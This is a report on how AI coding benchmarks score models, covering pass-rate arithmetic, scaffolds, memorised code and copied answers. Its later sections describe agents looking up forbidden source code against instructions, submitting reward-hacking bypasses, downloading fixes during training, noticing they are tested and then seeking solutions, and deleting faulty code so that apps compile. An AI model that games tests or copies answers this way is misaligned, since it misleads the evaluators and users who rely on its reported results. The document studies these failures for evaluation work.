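In ProgramBench, a submission with a cheating flag can't count as resolved even if it passes every test.

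The mean gives every task the same weight, although the number of tests per task in ProgramBench ranges from 224 to 14,645. A model that passed every test on the smallest task and half the tests on the largest would average 75% across the two tasks, but only 51% of their combined tests. Equal weights seem right because an AI agent decided how many tests to write, and a program with more tests isn't necessarily more important.

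On a typical task with 770 tests, a program can fail 38 and still meet the 95% threshold for "almost resolved". Those failures might all involve obscure error messages, or they might be every test of one important command, so an "almost resolved" program may still be far from usable.

The measures can even move in opposite directions. In *ProgramGym*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) built 1,648 practice tasks similar to ProgramBench's and used them to further train an open model, Qwen3.8-27B. Its mean test pass rate on ProgramBench rose from 34.87% to 42.84%, but the share of tasks it almost resolved fell from 3.5% to 1.5%, and it no longer resolved the one task it had resolved before. These drops are only four tasks and one task out of 200, so they may be chance. Still, reporting only the mean would hide the fact that the model resolved no additional tasks.

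### The arithmetic of passing everything

If a submission has a probability q of passing each test, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all n tests is qⁿ. A submission with a 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 tests would fail fewer than one test on average, but its chance of passing them all and counting as "resolved" would be 0.999⁷⁷⁰, or 46%. With a 99% chance on each test, it would be about 0.04%.

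Real failures come in clusters. If a program misreads dates, it will probably fail every test that involves a date. The table shows what happens if the 770 tests form 77 groups of ten, and the tests in each group always pass or fail together.

| Chance of passing each test | All 770 pass, if independent | All 770 pass, in groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.04% | 46% |
| 99.9% | 46% | 93% |
| 99.99% | 93% | 99% |

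The two columns have the same mean test pass rate but very different shares of resolved tasks. A 99% test pass rate is therefore a poor indicator of how often a model finishes a program, unless one also knows how its failures are distributed.

The same calculation applies on a smaller scale to ViBench 2.0, which averages 32 test plans per product. The best reported pass rate for individual plans is 98%. If failures were independent, about 52% of products (0.98³²) would fully work, but the best reported rate for products is 65%.

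The two best rates, 98% of plans and 65% of products, may belong to different models, so together they may not describe a single model. That would not explain why 65% is higher than expected. If 98% is the highest plan rate of any model, the model that delivered 65% of products passed at most 98% of its plans, and it would have delivered at most 52% of products if its failures were independent.

The natural explanation is that failures cluster, since a fault in how a product stores its data could break several plans at once. Mild clustering would be enough. When 98% of plans pass, the average product has 0.64 failed plans. If those failures all fall in 35% of products, each faulty product has about 1.8 on average, compared with 1.3 if failures were independent.

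Other explanations are possible, though. A true plan rate of 98.4% would round to 98% and give a prediction of 60%. Products also differ in their number of plans, and if half had 16 and half had 48, the prediction would be 55%. There are only 17 products, and if each was built once, the standard error would be about 12 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap. I would say only that the figures are consistent with mild clustering.

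Which of the two rates matters depends on who receives the product. A programmer could repair one or two failing plans, but a customer who can't program would be left with a product that doesn't fully work.

### Scoring repeated attempts

A model writes different code each time it attempts a task. Let q be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, then for a single task:

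- pass@1 = q
- success in at least one of k attempts, often written pass@k, = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ
- success in all k attempts, often written pass^k, = qᵏ

A benchmark averages pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3 over its tasks. If a model had a 60% chance of solving every task on each attempt, its pass@1 would be 60%, its pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts) would be 94%, and its pass^3 (success in all three attempts) would be 22%. A model that always solved the same 60% of tasks and never solved the others would score 60% on all three measures. The gap between pass@3 and pass^3 therefore reflects how much a model's results vary between attempts at the same task.

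Real models fall between these extremes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks from scientific research. On two-thirds of them, a given model succeeds either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, so extra attempts add little on tasks like these.

*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails, with 63 runs in total. The model succeeded in 58 runs (92%) and solved 20 tasks (95%) at least once. If each task was run three times, the one unsolved task accounts for three of the five failures. The other two failures were on one or two other tasks, so the model solved 18 or 19 tasks (86% or 90%) every time. The three measures are close here because the model scores near the maximum.

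Models with equal scores can also have different abilities. In a coding benchmark from Snorkel AI (2026), Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 tasks to the required standard of quality, but only 13 tasks were solved by all three, and 55 were solved by at least one. Someone using all three models could in principle get 55 tasks done, but only by recognising which solution was right. Any at-least-once score has this weakness as a guide to practical use, because the customer usually lacks the hidden tests that the evaluator uses to pick out the successful attempt.

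### Three scores for Claude Fable 5.1

Published lists give Claude Fable 5.1 three different scores on ProgramBench: 7.0%, 55.5% and 87.6%. They differ mainly because they measure different things.

| Score | Measure | Tasks | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0% | Resolved | 200 | Vals AI's run at maximum reasoning effort |
| 55.5% | Probably almost resolved | Probably 200 | Unclear |
| 87.6% | Hidden test pass rate | 166 | Anthropic's run without the six-hour limit |

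The lowest score matches a result in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which gives 7.00% with a margin of 1.81 percentage points. That margin is the standard error for 14 successes in 200 attempts, so the score almost certainly counts resolved tasks. Vals AI used two older models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for requests that Fable 5.1 refused. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, another coding benchmark, counting the tasks they assisted with as failures lowers Fable 5.1's score from 85.02% to 79.03%.

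The highest score comes from Anthropic, which used the same minimal scaffold as Yang and colleagues but removed the time limit. It also left out 34 tasks in which the original program passed less than 90% of the hidden tests. On the remaining 166 tasks, it counted only tests that the original program passed. AnotherWrapper, a site that compares models and their prices, lists the result as the "ProgramBench score" without mentioning these conditions.

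Anthropic's exclusions are reasonable, since a model shouldn't lose marks for failing a test that the original program also fails. The stricter measure requires passing every test, so even a perfect copy would fail if the original did. Without the exclusions, at least 34 of the 200 tasks would have been impossible to resolve fairly in Anthropic's set-up, limiting scores to at most 83%. Yang and colleagues had already discarded tests that the originals didn't pass consistently, so the remaining failures may come from differences between the machines that ran the tests.

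The 55.5% is harder to identify. It may be the share of tasks that were almost resolved, since it equals exactly 111 of 200 tasks and lies between the other two figures. It is unlikely to be a mean test pass rate, because Anthropic's result would imply an average of about 73% over all 200 tasks even if Fable 5.1 had failed every test on the 34 excluded tasks.

All three scores can be true at once, because a model can pass most of the tests on most programs, come within 5% of finishing just over half of them, and reproduce very few completely. But comparing one model's 87.6% with another's 7.0% would be a serious mistake, and readers can easily make it when a list of scores omits the measure.

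### One failed test in gotree

MirrorCode counts a program as solved only if every test passes. The rebuilds of gotree that passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests (99.95%) are Epoch AI's best-known success, but they fail under this rule. Epoch AI still describes the task as solved in its main text, and explains the failed test in a note that calls the result near-perfect. That description is fair, given how obscure the failed test is.

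Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild gotree, at a cost of $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2–17 weeks, or 80–680 working hours, which makes the model about 6 to 49 times as fast. This range is uncertain because the human time was estimated rather than measured in a timed trial. The $251 cost is far less than an engineer's pay for even two weeks.

Models that fail to rebuild a MirrorCode program completely still typically pass 90% or more of its tests, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. On gotree, a 90% pass rate would leave about 200 failures. Neither the all-or-nothing score nor a 90% threshold would distinguish a program with that many failures from one with a single obscure bug, although the difference would matter to a user.

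### Time, tokens and money

A score also depends on how long the model may work. The table compares four set-ups, three of them for ProgramBench.

| Set-up | Time limit | Other limits | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench, original | 6 hours | 1,000 steps | mini-SWE-agent |
| ProgramBench, Anthropic | None | Context window of 1 million tokens | mini-SWE-agent |
| ProgramBench, ProgramGym | 8 hours | Up to five rounds of writing code | Program-Agent |
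| MirrorCode leaderboard | 7 days | 10 billion tokens | ReAct agent with a scoring tool |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the context window is the number it can take into account at once. The scaffold for MirrorCode shortens the record of earlier work when the window fills up, so a run can use many more tokens than the window holds. Epoch AI runs each program on the leaderboard three times in each of its two languages and averages the results. The leaderboard score is therefore a form of pass@1, and a model gets no extra credit for succeeding once in three attempts.

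Epoch AI argues that a model needs a large budget to make a serious attempt at work that would take a person weeks. Many other benchmarks spend $1–10 per task, but one MirrorCode run on a large program cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help. The leaderboard's seven-day limit would have ended that run early. Epoch AI warns that leaderboard scores aren't directly comparable with those in its paper, where runs had no time limit and were allowed 1 billion tokens on all but the largest programs.

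The models that Yang and colleagues tested cost far less to run, averaging from 3 cents per task for GPT-5 mini to $27.09 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Spending more didn't reliably help, since Claude Opus 4.7 cost only $3.81 per task and had more "almost resolved" tasks than Sonnet.

The limits set by Yang and colleagues didn't hold most models back, but Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 29 tasks, or 14.5% of its total. Those were probably among the tasks where it had the most left to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran out of time on 5 tasks, and no other model did. Yang and colleagues base their conclusion that the limits didn't hold the models back on a figure for all models combined, which is that the agent chose to submit its work in 98.1% of 1,800 runs.

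An agent's choice to stop is also only weak evidence that more work wouldn't have helped. Agents in ProgramBench can't see the hidden tests, so they stop based on their own estimate of whether the program is finished. GPT-5.4 never changed an existing file in 39.5% of its runs, though it had hours left to keep comparing its program with the original. A larger limit wouldn't have changed this, but a scaffold that sent it back to check its work might have.

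### The dispute over ProgramBench's first results

Epoch AI and METR published MirrorCode's preliminary results in April 2026 as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. In May, Yang and colleagues reported that none of nine models had resolved any of ProgramBench's 200 tasks, including the small ones.

In an online discussion of the ProgramBench paper, a member of the MirrorCode team pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt almost every MirrorCode program up to the size of gotree but had resolved nothing in ProgramBench. They suspected that the ProgramBench team had run the models in a way that failed to bring out their full ability, that the tasks were unfair or impossible, or both. MirrorCode is a rival benchmark, and the team member said they hadn't yet had time to investigate.

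The token budget may have limited scores on MirrorCode. Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026) repeats Epoch AI's observation that models were still making progress on harder programs when they reached their token limits. Epoch AI thought Opus 4.6 would plausibly have rebuilt Pkl, a programming language, with more tokens.

ProgramBench uses a minimal scaffold so that scores would reflect the models. It uses mini-SWE-agent partly because other benchmarks already use it as a baseline, and it runs a single agent because teams of agents hadn't shown a consistent advantage on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench team takes a similar approach on its leaderboard, making general fixes and clarifying prompts but not tuning the set-up to raise scores.

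ProgramGym provides the best test of how much a scaffold can matter. Yang, Bao and colleagues, who are a separate team from ProgramBench's authors, compared Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, with their own Program-Agent, which works like this:

1. In one session, an "analyst" reads the documentation, explores the original program and writes down what it finds.
2. In a new session, an "implementer" writes the code from those notes, without access to the original.
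3. The analyst compares the new program with the original and lists the differences.
4. The implementer corrects them, and the cycle continues for up to five rounds of writing code. If a new version repeatedly fails to compile, the scaffold restores the last one that did.

With the same Qwen model, the mean test pass rate rose from 34.87% under Claude Code to 55.71% under Program-Agent. Most of the gain seems to come from the repeated rounds rather than from the division into roles. With a further-trained version of Qwen, Program-Agent reached 43.49% after one round, only slightly above Claude Code's 42.84%. Three rounds raised this to 54.13%, and five to 56.25%.

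This supports the suspicion of under-elicitation, at least for partial scores. It also weakens the argument that a fixed scaffold isolates the model's ability, because a fixed scaffold favours models that check their own work without being told to. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which already scored 57.68% under Claude Code, gained only 1.29 points from Program-Agent, and its lead over the original Qwen model shrank from 23 points to 3.

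Qwen resolved one of 200 tasks (0.5%) under each scaffold, and DeepSeek resolved none under either. Better scaffolding recovered a lot of missing behaviour but didn't produce more finished programs, so under-elicitation alone probably doesn't explain the original score of zero.

No model resolved a task in the original experiment, but a GPT model had done so by the time Snorkel AI interviewed John Yang a week after the release. On the official leaderboard of 11 May, from Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resolved 0.5% of tasks and almost resolved 13.5%. It used the same minimal scaffold as the original experiment, but with an extra-high reasoning setting instead of the company's default. At least one task was therefore possible, but the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the newer model and how much from the extra reasoning.

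The 34 programs that failed too many of their own tests in Anthropic's set-up also give some support to the suspicion about unfair tasks. MirrorCode's visible tests and its choice of programs may explain some of the gap between the benchmarks as well.

A fixed, simple scaffold is a sensible way to compare models cheaply, but it is a poor test of the most a model can do. ProgramBench's first results are better read as showing what nine models did with default settings and little prompting to continue.

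In later experiments, Anthropic graded Fable 5.1's unfinished programs at intervals and plotted the average test pass rate against time and tokens for each arrangement of agents. These curves are more informative than a score taken when the evaluators decided to stop, because a reader can choose a budget and see which arrangement does best at that point. A team of five agents reached 60% in half the time a single agent needed, but used more tokens. A lead agent that could create its own helpers achieved the highest final score. Anthropic advises using these results only to compare the arrangements, partly because another model completed at least one turn in 72% of the runs.

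## Memorised source code and copied answers

A benchmark score is evidence of programming ability only if the model worked out the program itself. When a task is based on a public source project, the model may remember the original code from training or find a copy while it works. These two problems need different remedies. NIST, the US government's standards agency, points out that an agent can find an answer online even when the task is newer than the model. Blocking internet access does not stop a model from using code it remembers from training.

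NIST counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, regardless of what the model intended or understood. When a solution does this, the score no longer measures what the evaluator thinks it does. Comparisons also become unfair, because a model that doesn't use an available copy can lose to a weaker model that does.

### Screening for remembered code

Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed to rebuild some that showed evidence of memorisation. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results but may have contributed to them, and it expects the ability to rebuild programs to carry over to code that models have never seen.

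The successes are more informative than the failures because they suggest that a model can rebuild a program without being able to recite it. The failures show that remembering some of the code isn't enough, but they don't show that memory is unhelpful, because the programs differ in other ways. Models are most likely to memorise famous programs, which tend to be large and hard to rebuild, so a model could get a lot of help from memory and still fail. Separating the effects of memory and difficulty would require memorised and unmemorised programs of equal difficulty, and a collection of 25 probably doesn't include enough of them.

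A screen can also miss what a model has memorised. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for functions whose logic a model had learned but whose text it didn't repeat. They gave the opening of a function to two versions of the same model, one from before and one from after training on a collection of code that included the function. An AI agent then ran the original function and both completions on about ten inputs. If the later version's completion matched the original on at least 80% of the inputs and the earlier version's didn't, the later version had probably learned the logic from the training data.

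Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met this test but looked substantially different from the original. A check for matching text would have missed more than 90% of the functions that the agent flagged by running them.

Those rates are low, even though the models saw each function's name and the code before it, which a model rebuilding jq doesn't see. But the researchers used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones memorised more. Memorisation was also more common for functions with many similar versions in the training data, so popular tools are probably a greater risk. Programmers have rewritten jq in Go and Rust, for example, so a model has had several chances to learn how it works.

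*Learned or Memorized* (Djiré, 2026) finds that the risk of memorisation depends heavily on both the task and the model, so evaluators cannot screen a program once and rely on the result for every model.

### Requiring another programming language

Yang and colleagues tried to make remembered code less useful by requiring models to write each ProgramBench program in a different language from the original. If models had been reproducing memorised code, their test pass rates should have fallen. Pass rates fell for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6, but rose by 4.2 points each for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5 mini, and hardly changed for the remaining models.

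Losing access to remembered code can't explain a gain. Yang and colleagues suggest that models are poor at choosing a language, and that the rule pushed some of them towards one they use better. The share of programs written in Python rose from 36% to 51%. The two Claude models' scores may have fallen because the rule made them give up a language that suited them, or because they could no longer use code they remembered. The trial changed both the choice of language and the access to remembered code, so its results can't separate the two effects.

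The rule also had nothing to forbid in half of the runs in the main experiment, because models had already used a different language from the original. If a model had matched the original language half the time, an average gain of 4.2 points would mean a gain of about 8 points in the runs that the rule affected.

Memory could have helped even if every score had stayed the same. A model that remembers a C program can translate it into Python, keeping the algorithms, the order of the checks and the wording of the error messages. MirrorCode's use of Ada has the same weakness, because a model can translate a remembered program into Ada too.

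### Newer projects, private tests and fresh recordings

Choosing recent projects, as E2EDevBench does, protects against memorisation only until models are trained on newer data, so designers who rely on it have to keep replacing their tasks. The protection also depends on when the code was written, which may be long before its last update, so AppForge's requirement that apps have been updated since 2022 offers little protection.

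New projects, however, lack the years of user complaints that make a program like jq a good standard of correctness. A new project may also closely resemble older ones, in which case a model can draw on what it remembers of them.

Another approach is to keep some tasks secret. Epoch AI has published 22 of MirrorCode's 25 programs and keeps the other three as a private test set. Secrecy prevents AI developers from training on those tasks and their tests, deliberately or by accident. But if the three programs are open source like the rest, their code may be in the training data anyway. Two of them supply 4 of the leaderboard's 30 tasks, which is too few to show whether a model does worse on private programs than on public ones.

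Using private source code would deal with both threats. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, does this with its own benchmark, CursorBench. Jain explains in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that when repositories aren't public, agents can still use the web as they would in real work. However, outsiders can't inspect the tasks, and Cursor has its own model to sell. As a compromise, NIST suggests that developers share benchmark data only on request.

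AppForge offers narrower protection against memorisation. Ran and colleagues wrote its tests and descriptions from new recordings of apps in use, so a model trained before the recordings were made can't have memorised either. But the source code of those apps was already public.

Lin gets a similar benefit by altering public tests. Some tasks in Multi-step SWE use official test collections, and a model may have memorised their expected outputs, so the benchmark also includes modified versions of the tests. The modified tests for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, for example, have different account balances. A model that has memorised only the published answers will fail the modified tests, but one that has memorised a correct program will still pass.

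Designers could also alter the reference program. If they changed a few of jq's rules before compiling it, a submission based on remembered code would give wrong answers wherever the model hadn't noticed the change. This would take little work, since the designers already have the source code, and it would test whether the model had studied the program it was given.

### What agents do with an internet connection

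Yang and colleagues also measured copying directly. They gave four models unrestricted internet access on ProgramBench but told them not to look up the source code. Nine AI judges then read the record of each run. The judges were models from three companies, to reduce the effect of any one model's bias. The researchers flagged a task if at least five judges found that the model had looked up the source code or submitted a wrapper around the original program.

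The judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3 Flash, but only 1% for GPT-5 mini. For the first three models, looking up source code accounted for 79–95% of the violations. The judges disagreed on 40–57% of those models' tasks, but their majority verdicts may still be reliable. If a single dissenting vote counts as disagreement, nine judges who each erred independently on 6% of tasks would disagree on 43% of them, and the majority would nearly always be right.

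But many of the disagreements were about what counts as cheating. In two runs, a slightly different rule would have reversed the judges' 5–4 verdict. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the code of outside libraries that happened to be on the machine, though not the code of the program it was rebuilding, and the majority called this a violation. In the other, it read the project's public documentation online, and the majority said this was not a violation.

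The figure for Sonnet is more certain than the one for Opus, because the nine judges were unanimous about whether Sonnet had cheated on many of its tasks, while Opus had more close votes. Yang and colleagues concluded that they could neither trust the agents to follow the rule nor reliably detect violations, so they blocked internet access entirely.

### How much copying adds to a score

An agent that copies an answer might have been able to work it out anyway. Jain's audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of code changes that OpenAI recommended but later withdrew its support for, makes it possible to estimate how often this is true. An AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting, with the pass/fail results hidden. It found that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the public web and less often from the project's stored history.

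Jain then removed the history, blocked nearly all internet access and reran the models on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

| Benchmark | Model | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
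| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 solved about 637 tasks with open access and retrieved the fix for about 400 of them. With restricted access, it solved about 103 fewer. It could therefore probably solve around three-quarters of those 400 tasks without retrieving the fix, though it may have solved some of them from memory.

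Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them (68%).

Copying raises scores by much less than the share of copied answers suggests, but still by enough to distort comparisons between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by about 15 points with open access but only 6 with restricted access. More than half of the apparent progress came from the newer model using material that the older one hardly used.

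Blocking legitimate research, such as reading documentation, could account for some of the lost points, but this effect was probably small because Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on either benchmark. The audit is also more credible because Composer 2.5, which had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, is Cursor's own model.

Jain found that agents tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping. This is a problem for application-development benchmarks, where models often stop too early and evaluators have good reason to tell them to keep going.

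Newer results suggest that leading models no longer need to copy on this kind of task. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs. With the network closed, it solved 99.4% of the tasks. The researchers had corrected hundreds of faulty tasks, so this score isn't comparable with the 73.0% for Opus 4.8. They acknowledge that the fixes were public before the models were trained, and that closing the network doesn't affect what a model already remembers.

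### Cheating on long tasks

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, looked for reward hacking of every kind on 20 long tasks, including rebuilding libraries and cloning products. They ran 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on each task, for a total of 1,300 runs. An AI judge helped score each run for suspicious behaviour. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards cheating, such as opening a file that contained a solution. In 10.2%, it submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the task.

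None of those 132 submissions earned a passing score, which is a good result for the benchmark's defences. However, if an agent cheated without leaving a trace, the audit would count its success as honest, so Desai and colleagues treat both percentages as lower bounds.

The attempts were concentrated in tasks that involved reconstructing existing software, which most of the open-source benchmarks require. Their frequency also varied greatly between models. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, but Claude Opus 4.7 did so in only 0.5%.

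These rates vary between benchmarks and seem to depend on the scaffold too. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the two models looked much alike: restricting access lowered Opus 4.7's score by 4.3 points at its highest setting and GPT-5.5's by 3.4 points. In a subset of SWE-Marathon's failed runs, reward hacking accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures with a simple open-source scaffold and 24% with OpenAI's own.

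Training may encourage this behaviour. Developers often train coding models on tasks made from public projects and reward the attempts that pass the tests. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on one such model, describes an audit of 66 training sessions from which the developers had already removed the project's history. In 24 of them, the agent downloaded the project or the fix instead. In another set of training tasks, 11 of the 19 attempts that earned full reward relied on downloads. A model rewarded for this in training will presumably be more likely to look for an existing answer during a benchmark.

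### Models that remark on being tested

Agents sometimes write that they are probably taking a test. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, counted how often this happened on Snorkel AI's benchmark of code changes. Researchers read a sample of runs to find signs of this, such as a mention of hidden tests, and an AI agent then searched for similar signs in runs on 50 tasks. The agent found them in 49% of Claude Fable 5's runs, 16.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's, 6% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 2% of GPT-5.5's.

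These figures measure what models write, which may differ from what they have worked out. Some companies also show less of a model's reasoning than others, so part of the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 may come from how much of each model's reasoning was visible.

Ehrenberg found that models that recognised a test also tended to search for existing solutions, although recognising a test isn't itself cheating. In one run, Fable 5 recognised that its task matched a real change to a public project and checked whether it could go online to read that change. Recognising a test can also affect the code a model writes. GPT-5.5 planned to accept several alternative names for its settings so that hidden tests would work whichever name they used. This is sensible when the task doesn't state the names the tests use, but a customer would have no use for the extra ones.

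In Jain's audit, an agent drew a similar conclusion from its environment. Its task was to fix an old bug in jq, but the copy of jq on the machine was newer than the fix. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug, inferred that someone had already fixed it, and went looking for the fix.

### Safeguards against copying

The table lists the main safeguards, with examples of benchmarks that use them.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Examples |
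|---|---|---|
| Blocking the internet, or allowing only a short list of sites | Looking up the original code | ProgramBench, MirrorCode, Senior SWE-Bench |
| Removing the project's history and leftover files | Finding the answer on the machine | ProgramBench, SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
| Grading on a separate machine | Relying on the original program or interfering with the scoring | MirrorCode, SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
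| Reviewing the records of runs | Keeping credit for a copied answer | SWE-Marathon, Terminal-Bench |
| Having an agent try to cheat before release | Publishing a task with an easy shortcut | SWE-Marathon |

ProgramBench also deletes any copy of the original executable from a submission before grading it. Its instructions still forbid cheating, mainly so that agents don't waste time on cheats that won't work.

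Epoch AI tested MirrorCode's safeguards by telling agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded with the current scaffold. This is stronger evidence than finding no cheating in ordinary runs, where agents may not have tried to cheat. A more capable agent might still find a way to cheat that these agents missed. According to Ehrenberg, the ProgramBench team has since written about agents reward hacking on its benchmark even with the internet blocked.

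Published scores don't always come from protected versions. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, describes four coding-agent benchmarks whose official versions all gave agents some access to the answers. Poolside corrected the copies it used and found no significant cheating in its own runs. A company that used the official versions without checking could have reported higher scores for equally good models.

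Full records of each run let other people look for such problems later. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* requires them for every passing attempt and gives a score of zero to any attempt that found its answer online. SWE-bench was already publishing its records when users discovered that agents could find future fixes in a project's history, so the community could check how much the flaw had affected results. Yang and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the solutions in the 20 most recent leaderboard submissions had exploited it.

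## What models have scored and where their submissions fail

Scores on these benchmarks have risen quickly since October 2025. The table lists the main results by date, but the rows come from different tests with different limits, so they don't form a single trend.

| Date | Benchmark | Model | Score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AppForge | GPT-5, high reasoning | 14.85% | Apps passing every test on the first attempt |
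| October 2025 | AppForge | GPT-5, high reasoning | 18.81% | The same, after the model has seen its compiler errors |
| 6 May 2026 | ProgramBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% / 3.0% | Resolved / almost resolved |
| 11 May 2026 | ProgramBench | GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | 0.5% / 13.5% | Resolved / almost resolved |
| August 2026 | MirrorCode | Claude Fable 5 | 64% (second-hand figure) | Attempts passing every test |
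| September 2026 | ProgramBench | Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.0% | Resolved |
| November 2026 | ViBench 2.0 | Best model | 65% | Builds passing every test plan |

AppForge has the oldest scores. In May 2026 its results page, *Analyze Results*, still listed only models from the original paper, so its scores are for models from 2025. The ways those models failed are still informative.

### What compiler errors hide

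Ran and colleagues tested 12 models on AppForge, counting three reasoning settings of GPT-5 separately. Each model wrote a whole app without running it, then could repair the code using the compiler's error messages. The table shows results for eight models as numbers of apps out of 101, converted from percentages.

| Model | Apps that compile, before → after | Apps that pass every test, before → after |
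|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 46 → 83 | 15 → 19 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 81 → 91 | 12 → 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 → 69 | 8 → 14 |
| GLM-4.5 | 25 → 45 | 5 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 → 78 | 1 → 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 → 27 | 1 → 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15 → 45 | 0 → 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 → 75 | 1 → 1 |

Ran and colleagues conclude that the error messages help with compiling much more than with correctness. In absolute terms they are right. The seven models other than GPT-4.1, which is a special case, gained 170 apps that compile but only 25 that pass every test.

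In relative terms, though, the number of apps that compiled and the number that passed every test both rose by about 60%. Roughly one compiled app in six passed every test both before the repairs (42 of 268) and after them (67 of 438). The repaired apps therefore seem to have been about as good, on average, as those that compiled the first time. An app can't be tested until it compiles, and once its compiler errors are fixed, it usually turns out to have other faults.

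Further rounds of repair improved compilation much more than test results. Over several rounds, Qwen3-Coder's compilation rate rose from 33.7% to 98% and DeepSeek-V3's from 7.9% to 63.4%, but their test results levelled off after two or three rounds, at around 23% and 14%. Ran and colleagues call the test figures functional success rates. They are more likely to be average test pass rates, since a 23% success rate would put Qwen3-Coder ahead of GPT-5, which the paper names as the best model.

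It isn't surprising that the results levelled off, because a compiler can detect when a button's code refers to something that doesn't exist, but not when the button restores the wrong note. To fix that, the model would have to run the app or see a test result.

The most common compiler error, at 39.7% of the total, was a failure to link resources. An Android app keeps its images, text and screen layouts in separate files, and its code refers to them by name. If the layout of the notes app's main screen refers to an icon called `ic_bin` that the model never created, the build fails. Each file might look sensible by itself, so a model that is good at writing single functions can still make this mistake often.

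### How GPT-4.1 lost most of its code

GPT-4.1 went from 7 apps that compiled to 75, by far the largest gain, but it finished no more apps than before. Its average test pass rate fell slightly, from 2.44% to 1.85%. Its average app shrank from 367 lines to 58, and from 8 files to fewer than 3.

Ran and colleagues found that models removed code that caused errors instead of repairing it. In a to-do list app, for example, GPT-4.1 deleted the faulty contents of a function. An empty function compiles but no longer provides the feature. The researchers say that GPT-4.1 "evades" development in this way in 91% of tasks and Kimi K2 in 65%.

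The example is clear, but evasion may not explain all of the missing code. About 73 of GPT-4.1's original failures came from one missing statement in the app's configuration file, which can be fixed by adding a single line. Emptying functions also wouldn't make whole files disappear. GPT-4.1 may often have corrected the configuration file and returned only the files it had changed, when the evaluation needed a complete app. Such an app could compile but fail when opened, because the code for its main screen would be missing. That would fit the paper's finding that 66 of the 75 compiled apps failed to start.

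If this guess is right, some of the apparent evasion came from models misunderstanding the answer format. The app doesn't work in either case. Clearer instructions, or a scaffold that lets the model edit files in place, would fix a formatting problem but wouldn't stop a model from emptying functions to satisfy the compiler.

In both cases, the compilation rate can be misleading. GPT-4.1 would seem to have improved tenfold if judged by whether its code compiled.

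### ProgramBench since May 2026

The original ProgramBench experiment covered nine models, and none resolved a task. According to Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 almost resolved 3.0% of the tasks, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other six models had no almost-resolved tasks. Still, the submission passed at least 75% of the tests in 207 of the 1,800 runs, and 88 of the 200 tasks had at least one such submission.

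The zero score lasted less than a week. Lieret (2026) announced on 12 May that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task at both its high and extra-high reasoning settings, with one solution in C and the other in Python. SuanNi, in *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*, notes that GPT-5.5's cheaper settings still fell short. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) ranks the extra-high setting first among 13 entries.

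This first success shows that at least one task was possible, which answers the literal claim of the essay *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* The essay argues that the hidden tests can include obscure behaviour that the model has no practical way to find. That could still be true of many other tasks, and a benchmark with some impossible tasks would have a maximum score below 100%.

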